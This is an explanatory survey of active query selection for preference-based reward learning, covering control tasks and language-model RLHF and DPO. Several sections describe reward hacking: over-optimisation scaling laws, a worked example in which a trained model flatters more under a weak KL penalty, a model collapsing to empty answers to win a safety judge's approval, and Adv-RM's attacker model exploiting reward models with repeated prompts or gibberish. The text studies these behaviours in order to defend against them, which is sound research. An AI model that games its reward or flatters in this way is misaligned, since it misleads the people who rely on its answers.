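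In experiments reported in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models reliably judged trajectories similar to the labelled ones but did poorly on unfamiliar trajectories that the agent reached by exploring. Errors on trajectories close to the current policy did the most harm because they directly distorted the next update.

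Their method, PPE, has two parts. The first uses a detector of unfamiliar inputs to find nearby regions that the labelled data cover poorly, and sends the agent there. The second draws questions from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. The familiar ones keep the reward model accurate for the agent's current behaviour, while the unfamiliar ones prepare it for what the agent will do next. On a range of continuous control tasks, PPE used both feedback and practice more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. An earlier version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stressed accuracy near the current policy but also found that encouraging diverse feedback made the method substantially more efficient.

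The results of PPE and QPA are both consistent with the view that a clip is useful if it is close to what the agent is doing now or might do soon, although their advice about unfamiliar clips may seem opposite. PPE's unfamiliar clips come from places the agent might enter next, while QPA's extra questions came from the whole history of training. The alternative to choosing such clips is to keep the agent near labelled behaviour, as the KL penalty does in training language models.

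Two other methods look for where the agent is likely to make its next mistakes. *UBP2* (2026) favours pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. It also plans and carries out trajectories whose consequences are uncertain, to learn how the environment works. Pace and colleagues' Sim-OPRL, by contrast, avoids uncertain consequences because its agent can't try anything out to check its predictions.

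*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a handwritten reward and trains an agent on it. People then compare the agent's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only at the steps where it was wrongly high. If the agent has found a way to exploit the reward, the first comparisons will probably show it.

### Scoring a question by the answers it helps to predict

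These methods rely on rules of thumb about which behaviour is relevant. A more general approach is to write down the situations that matter and measure how much each question would reveal about them. Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed such a score in 2023, called expected predictive information gain (EPIG). The designer supplies a distribution of target questions Q*, and the score of a possible query Q is:

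EPIG(Q) = average over Q* of [H(answer to Q*) − expected H(answer to Q*, once Q is answered)]

H is the entropy formula from before. Unlike ordinary information gain, EPIG counts only the drop in uncertainty about the target answers.

Suppose the reward models are unsure where the goal ends and where the trap ends, and learning one tells them nothing about the other. For a clip at the goal's edge, half of the models give 80% to the answer "good" and the other half give 20%. At the trap's edge, half give 95% to "unsafe" and the other half give 5%. The scores, in bits, depend on the target:

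| Score | Clip at the goal's edge | Clip at the trap's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| EPIG, all target questions about the goal's edge | 0.10 | 0 |
| EPIG, target questions divided equally | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Information gain is higher for the trap question because the models make firmer predictions there, so one answer gives more information about which of them are right. But an agent that starts at (0, 0) goes straight to the goal and never meets the trap. With the first target, the trap question has an EPIG of zero. The answer to a question about the goal's edge would match the answer to a target question 68% of the time, which gives an EPIG of 1 − H(0.68) = 0.10 bits.

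EPIG can never exceed information gain, because an answer helps predict other answers only through what it reveals about the reward function. The gap between the two scores is the information about the reward function that does not help predict the target answers.

The example also shows why ordinary information gain tends to increasingly favour irrelevant inputs. A neural network can be unsure about many separate regions, and information gain weights them all equally. As labels accumulate around the agent's usual behaviour, uncertainty there shrinks, and the highest-scoring inputs increasingly lie elsewhere. If only a small part of the space matters, most of those inputs will be irrelevant. This may partly explain why information gain did worse than random choice in Park and Collins's simulations with the most outcomes.

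EPIG resembles Ellis and colleagues' score, which is based on predicted answers in the setting where the agent will work. Both require the designer to know that setting, or at least have examples of it. If the target is the current policy's behaviour, the system has to update the target whenever the agent improves.

Another limitation is that EPIG treats all wrong predictions alike. In the example, the trap question scores higher than the goal question only when more than about 15% of the target questions concern the trap. But a step in the trap has a reward of −10 and a step in the goal only +1, so a designer might want to ask about the trap even if far fewer of the target questions concern it.

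Information about the best policy would match the agent's needs more closely. Feng and colleagues call an earlier method that seeks this information promising but computationally demanding. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* also aims to identify the best policy. Its method starts with recorded preferences that may be biased or off-distribution, then explores to correct them.

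### Keeping questions and agent inside recorded data

One way to keep the agent close to behaviour that people have labelled is to draw both the queries and the agent's training data from the same recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) does this with a method called OPRL. It chooses pairs of clips from a fixed set of trajectories, asks a person which clip is better and fits a reward model to the answers. It then uses the model to assign a reward to every recorded step and trains an agent on the result, without further contact with the environment. Every clip shows something that really happened, so the queries contain no impossible events and producing them causes no new accidents.

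Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual benchmarks needed a reward model. On many of them, an agent trained with the same reward at every step did about as well as one trained with the true reward. For one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the constant reward led to a score of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward. Algorithms that learn from recordings tend to imitate them, so the reward hardly matters if the recorded behaviour is already good, and a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the questions were well chosen.

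They therefore concentrated on five tasks where uninformative rewards did real damage. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100, the results were:

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Larger maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Cheetah, recordings of random movement | 96 | 114 | 101 |
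| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Shin and colleagues write that choosing questions by disagreement outperformed choosing them at random on all five tasks, but random questions did better on merging traffic. The kitchen results are also less impressive than they look, because even the true reward led to a raw score of only about 0.3, so small changes produce large percentages. All the scores are averages of three runs with simulated answers. Encouragingly, the two maze tasks needed only 10 to 15 questions. Disagreement also seems to help more here than it did in the experiments with a changing agent, possibly because the pool of clips stays the same, so labels can't go out of date.

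OPRL also learned behaviour that no recording showed in full. It learned to circle a maze anticlockwise from recordings of a dot moving between random points. After 25 questions about another maze, it learned to reach a goal by a longer route that avoided a forbidden area. It also learned to balance a pole on a cart for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings of random movements it learned from. In a pilot study, all six participants successfully taught the circling behaviour.

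The agent can do this because it joins pieces of different recordings, but joining them can also go wrong. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the recorded trips follow the routes A–C–E, A–D–F and B–D–E. An agent that starts at A can combine the last two into A–D–E, a route that nobody has recorded or judged as a whole. The best route from A is A–C–E, but the reward model predicts 3 for the step from D to E when the true reward is 2, which makes A–D–E look better.

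The proposed remedy is to train the agent at first mainly to imitate whole recorded trajectories with high predicted returns, then gradually give it more freedom to choose individual steps by their predicted value.

*OPRIDE* (2026) also works with recordings, but chooses questions by differences in estimated value between trajectories, so that the answers help find the best policy. It adjusts the discount factor, γ, to limit the effect of reward errors. The bound from Hu and colleagues shows how this could help, because reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the multiplier 1 / (1 − γ) from 100 to 20. A lower γ also gives less weight to distant rewards, including real ones.

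Confining the agent to recordings works only if the recordings cover the situations it will meet. On the map, the recorded paths near (0, 0) contain every piece of a route from there to the goal but no part of a safe route from (1, 1), and no question built from those paths can be about the trap.

### Whether this contradicts the case for strange questions

Hu and colleagues found that questions about behaviour outside the policy's range were wasteful, while Reddy and colleagues deliberately created such questions and found them useful. The two results are compatible because the agents were in different situations.

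QPA's agent can act freely while it learns, and it is tested in the environment where it trained. If it enters a new region, its recent trajectories will include that region and the person can judge it. On the map, the recent trajectories of an agent that practises from (0, 0) would not include the trap. That does no harm in a test from (0, 0), where ReQueST had no advantage, but in a test from (1, 1) the agent needs a label for the trap more than any other label.

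The question EPIG ranks highest depends on the target. When all the target questions are about the goal's edge, the best question concerns the goal. When they are divided equally between the goal and the trap, the trap question scores more than five times as high as the goal question. The first target describes the policy distribution when the agent practises from (0, 0), and the second is closer to what the agent would encounter if it also had to work from (1, 1).

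Car Racing is harder to reconcile with QPA's results. The training and test conditions were the same, yet ReQueST's agent did much worse without questions about behaviour with low predicted reward, which showed the car leaving the road. This is probably because the agent searches the learned dynamics for the plan with the highest predicted reward, rather than following a policy that changes a little at a time. If the reward model overrates the grass, the plan can lead there at once. The reward model therefore has to be right about every route the planner might evaluate, including routes that a trained car would never take.

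An agent like QPA's could learn about the grass by driving onto it, because its recent clips would then show the mistake. That is harmless in a simulator, and Hu and colleagues tested QPA only on simulated robots. With a real car, someone would have to accept the crash or find another way to ask about it.

A direct test would run both methods on one task and vary only where the finished agent starts. If this account is right, recent clips should do at least as well as composed clips when the agent starts where it practised, and composed clips should overtake them as more test runs start elsewhere. The designer of a real system would still have to guess how often the agent will start elsewhere, because that can't be estimated from its training data.

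## Choosing which language-model answers to compare

For a language model, a query is usually a prompt with two answers. Language models also generate the answers, so nobody has to compose them by optimisation, and nearly all are fluent. People can read them but may still find two answers hard to compare. The harder problem is deciding which of the many readable pairs to label.

### Fluent by construction

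In ReQueST, the generative model is separate from the agent, and its likelihood p(τ) leaves out the probability of the agent's actions. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text so far with that token added. This step is deterministic, so every factor of p(τ) after the prompt equals 1. ReQueST's penalty would therefore be the same for a page of gibberish and a helpful reply to the same prompt.

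The restraint has to come from the action probabilities instead, and the language model supplies them:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. Sampling answers from π makes a penalty unnecessary, because an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost never be sampled. But the system can then choose only from the answers the models produce. If a flaw appears in one answer in 10,000, a pool of 30 answers has a 0.3% chance of containing it.

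### What each penalty keeps close

An optimiser comes back into play when developers train the agent to earn predicted reward. Most of them restrain it with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − λ × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the predicted reward, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model before preference training. The average of the bracket over the agent's own answers is the KL divergence from the reference model. The term λ log π_ref resembles ReQueST's λ log p(τ), since it lowers the score of answers to which a fixed model assigns low probability. The term −λ log π encourages variety by penalising an agent for repeating the same few answers.

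The best policy under this objective is:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

ReQueST maximizes an expression like this one, whereas the trained language model samples from it, so the model's answers can stay as varied as usual.

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly rates the flattering answer 1 point higher. The trained agent then flatters 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.2.

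| | ReQueST's likelihood penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What it restrains | One query at a time | The agent's answers, on average |
| What it keeps them close to | What the learned environment model predicts | What the reference model would write |
| When it applies | While the system chooses questions | While the agent trains |
| Danger if it is too weak | People see impossible clips | The agent exploits errors in the reward model |

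If the candidate answers come from the agent, the KL penalty affects the questions without selecting them, because a lower λ lets the answers drift further from the reference model. The penalty is an average over prompts, so it can stay low even when the agent departs far from the reference model on a few of them. A departure of 100 nats on 1% of prompts adds only 1 nat to the average.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula for the best policy for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π / π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model, and developers can fit it directly to the comparisons. If training doubles an answer's probability, the answer's implicit reward rises by 0.69λ.

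### Over-optimisation

As an agent moves away from the reference model, its predicted reward keeps rising, but its answers eventually get worse. This is over-optimisation, a gradual form of reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the person. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

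They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d × (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended n to 60,000.

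Less encouragingly, they found that a stronger KL penalty stopped the agent earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

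Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the reference model is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The K that the comparisons can support grows with the logarithm of M. Allowing a much larger K risks over-optimisation without raising the limit on the gain. If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support a K of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by 14%, to 4.5σ.

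The predicted growth explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. However, their theory assumes the developer picks pairs without any information about the rewards, so it does not directly cover active learning.

### Avoiding the same question many times

Developers usually send pairs of answers to annotators in batches, because retraining a large model after every label would be too slow. If they choose pairs by scoring each one separately, a batch can contain near-duplicates, such as several pairs of answers to the same prompt.

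Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, therefore add a term for variety. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest value of:

information gain + β × entropy of the selected prompts

The information gain comes from an ensemble of small networks that share the features of one fixed language model, like one of the designs in *RewardUQ*. The entropy measures how widely the selected prompts spread out in the language model's feature space, where similar prompts lie close together. Up to a constant, a prompt's contribution is:

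log D − ψ(n + 1) / d

D measures the distance to the prompt's near neighbours, n is the number of nearby prompts already selected, d is the number of dimensions and ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. In a two-dimensional feature space, the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.17. BAL-PM updates n after each choice, so the prompts in a batch soon spread out even though the information gain stays the same until new labels arrive.

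The test used people's existing comparisons of text summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well. On news summaries, which were absent from the training data, it needed 68% fewer. Plain information gain did no better than random choice on the Reddit posts, and only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct. BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed on the Reddit posts by about as much with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

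This is good evidence, based on real people's labels, that repetition was making information gain less effective. But Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences, and left the effect on a trained agent to future work.

The entropy term discourages repetition but doesn't protect against outliers. It favours prompts whose neighbours are far away, the opposite of Settles and Craven's density weighting. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered around the feature space. The pool in their experiments consisted of real posts and articles, which probably limited this problem.

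### Wide coverage and moderate gaps

The choice of answers matters as well as the choice of prompts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, return to a quantity from classical statistics, Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's weights. If two answers differ by δ in a single feature, and the predicted chance that people prefer the first is p, the comparison contributes:

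δ² × p × (1 − p)

The factor δ² favours answers that differ a lot, while p(1 − p) favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain. The two factors pull against each other, because a large difference usually makes the outcome obvious. If each unit of the feature is worth one unit of reward, the result is:

| Difference δ | Predicted preference p | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
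| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

In the best pair of answers, one is clearly favoured but not certain to win. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a certain winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

With several features, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and Shen and colleagues select the batch that maximises its determinant, a rule statisticians call D-optimal design. Suppose the reward depends on politeness and accuracy. The determinant is zero for two pairs that differ only in politeness, because they give no information about accuracy, but it is positive if one pair differs in politeness and the other in accuracy. The rule therefore spreads the questions over the features without a separate term for variety. A second version also counts the information in earlier labels, which makes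 it close to maximising information gain.

The last layer of a deep network takes a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers, rather than features known in advance. Shen and colleagues applied the rule to these computed features. They compared eight selection methods on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models as annotators. Each round offered 22,500 possible pairs. Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the alternatives, and their results varied less between runs. The alternatives included choosing the most uncertain pairs and choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Smaller batches, with more frequent retraining, improved the results further.

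In most cases, the methods also learned faster when they could compare answers to different prompts. A reward model can score any answer, so it can compare these as easily as answers to the same prompt, but people might find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

### Thirty models and a preference for large gaps

Answers from a single model may be much alike. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead collects an answer to each prompt from each of 30 open-weight models of widely varying sizes. An ensemble predicts each answer's reward and a range of plausible values for it. A selection rule then picks one pair per prompt, a large language model judges it, and the system retrains the ensemble on the growing dataset.

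The pure-uncertainty baseline, InfoMax, picks the pair for which the plausible preference probabilities cover the widest range. Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that look for large gaps in quality:

- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's.
- **DRTS** (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random set of plausible rewards and takes the best answer, then draws another set and takes the worst.

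For example, answer A might have a predicted reward of 2.0 ± 0.3, answer B 1.8 ± 1.0 and answer C −1.0 ± 0.3:

| Pair | Plausible chance that people prefer the first answer | Width of the range | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% to 82% | 57 points | 1.5 |
| A and C | 92% to 97% | 6 points | 3.6 |
| B and C | 82% to 98% | 17 points | 4.1 |

InfoMax picks A and B, two good answers whose order is unclear. DeltaUCB picks B and C, although the judge will almost certainly prefer B.

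To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model, both with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, as an average over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

| Selection | Answers to judge per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
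|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the gap-seeking rules did better than those fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for the claim that the method can match older datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset. The claim also applies only to labels, and generating 30 answers to every prompt takes a great deal of computing.

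InfoMax was worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its small lead for the reward model was within the margin that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. They say large gaps work better because clear differences provide a less noisy training signal. This makes sense for DPO, which uses each pair as an example of what to write and what to avoid, so a pair can be a good example even when its label is predictable and therefore adds little information.

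The method in the last row of the table always pairs a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It used no judge or ensemble, yet it had the best average for fine-tuning, which suggests that uncertainty estimates contributed little to those results. However, it produced by far the worst reward model, probably because its pairs were so uniform, and it did badly with two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB were more reliable across these uses.

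### When random choice is enough

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the candidate answers come from the model being trained and change as it learns. Their selector first ranks prompts by entropy, which is high when the model assigns low probability to its own answers. It then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward from the top prompts. Reward models or models from the GPT-5 family labelled the pairs.

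They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the answer from the model before preference training. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, model and judge, and active selection in the other 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Random choice did better in all six comparisons judged by GPT-5 models. In two of these, active selection had a win rate of 49%, so the judge slightly preferred the answers from before preference training.

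Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random choice, at 181 seconds rather than 9 for one cycle of choosing and training.

The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained to give harmless answers, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 and 12 percentage points with two of the four judges, and raised it slightly with the other two. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed with any judge. The two large drops are averages over three runs, some of which collapsed. In one example of collapse, the model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing while its win rate rose above 70%, probably because the judge was a safety reward model and empty answers are harmless.

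The benefit was inconsistent. When Gemma-2B trained on general instructions with a different reward model, accuracy fell by more than 9 points on average under either method. With Llama-3.2-3B and a weak judge, active selection lowered accuracy by 9 points, while random choice raised it by 1. Oh and colleagues describe the stabilising effect as a niche benefit that does not justify the extra time. They also note that the study covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters, two sources of prompts and one selector.

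### Why the two studies disagree

Four differences could explain why active selection did so well in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and so poorly in online DPO.

The candidate pool probably matters most. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random answers differ by 1.1 on average, while the best and worst of 30 differ by 4.1. A rule that looks for large gaps can then find much larger ones than random choice would. But if the pool has only four answers, all from the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a random pair differs by 0.3 on average, and even a perfect rule could raise that only to 0.6. Oh and colleagues' selector also looked for large gaps, so preferring them is not enough if the pool contains few.

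The training method also matters. Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a finished dataset, much of which may have been unlike what the model would write. In online DPO, the current model writes every candidate. Oh and colleagues suggest that this makes even a random pair informative, which fits the success of asking about random recent behaviour in control tasks.

Poor labelling is a less convincing explanation. Language models or reward models supplied the labels in both studies, and active selection did no better when Oh and colleagues used their strongest judges.

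Finally, the studies measured different things. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. DRTS also led on mathematics, factual accuracy and following instructions, but by smaller margins. Oh and colleagues used standard benchmarks mainly to detect damage, so they might have missed some of these improvements.

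No study has yet varied these factors one at a time. Running the same selector on answers from one model and then from 30 models, with everything else equal, would test the most likely explanation. Across the studies, though, choosing by uncertainty has not reliably improved fine-tuned models.

Other selectors have done better with DPO. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) generates new candidates from the current model in each round, as Oh and colleagues do, but chooses pairs using the model's own gradients, which show how each answer would change its weights. A pair scores highly if its two gradients differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. Lin and colleagues report that this consistently outperforms existing methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels. The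 negative result may therefore be due more to the selector tested than to active learning in general.

Even a good selector may make little difference to behaviour. In the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of comparisons from 100,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 4%. If the same curve holds for well-chosen questions, a selector that makes each label as informative as two would halve the number of labels needed for the same result, but would hardly improve the agent if the number of labels stayed the same.

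### Asking about unfamiliar answers on purpose

The candidate answers are readable even when they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so some researchers deliberately ask about the unfamiliar ones. The reward model is most likely to be wrong about those answers.

Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, use an energy score to find answers that the reward model may have misjudged. They get trusted labels for those answers and use the labels to update both the reward model and the language model. They report better answers on the MT-Bench benchmark and better judgements on RewardBench.

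*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) gives one way to compute an energy score from the predicted rewards r₁ and r₂ of two answers:

Energy = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Researchers first used energy scores with classifiers, where a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. The formula is attractive because it uses only the reward model's outputs, not its training data or internal features. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, their energy is −3.1. If the rewards are −2 and −3, the energy is 1.7, so the second pair looks less familiar.

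This version has two weaknesses for finding reward hacking, which a different energy score might avoid. An answer that the reward model badly overrates has a high reward and therefore a low energy, so it looks familiar. The energy also depends on the rewards' arbitrary zero point, since adding 10 to every reward lowers every energy by 10. If the zero point varies from prompt to prompt, energies can't be compared across prompts.

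### Training a model to find overrated answers

A more direct approach is to search for answers that the reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to do this. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second opinion R₂. The attacking model maximises:

R₁(x, y) − k × R₂(x, y)

The attacking model earns R₁ − kR₂ only if R₁ scores its answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt; otherwise it receives a heavy penalty. With k = 10, an answer that scores 1.5 with R₁ and −2 with R₂ earns 21.5, while one that scores 1.5 with both earns −13.5. The large k matters because two reward models can give different scores to an answer that both rate as good. In tests against a gold model, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with unequal weights and 16% of the time with equal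 ones.

The objective resembles ReQueST's high-reward and uncertainty functions combined, without a likelihood penalty. The resulting answers were often far from fluent. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. Another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third rewarded missing punctuation. Human judges agreed that an ordinary answer was better than the attack in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

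Bukharin and colleagues then add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer, and retrain the reward model. They assume the ordinary answer in each pair is better, so they do not ask people for labels. After two rounds of attacks and retraining, the attack no longer worked.

Agents could then train for two to three times as many steps before their answers deteriorated. The best quality they reached improved only slightly, so the main benefit was resistance to over-optimisation. Two rounds of Adv-RM took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

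The same study helps explain why disagreement is an inconsistent guide. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality according to the gold model among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacking model's answers. High disagreement can therefore reveal a bad answer, but a selector that ranks only ordinary answers has to rely on small differences in disagreement, which may be mostly noise.

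Adv-RM cannot find an answer that both reward models overrate, just as ensemble disagreement could not find the trap when all four networks agreed about it. Asking people to judge some of the answers that every reward model rates highly would catch some of these errors, but it would require human labels that Adv-RM does not need.
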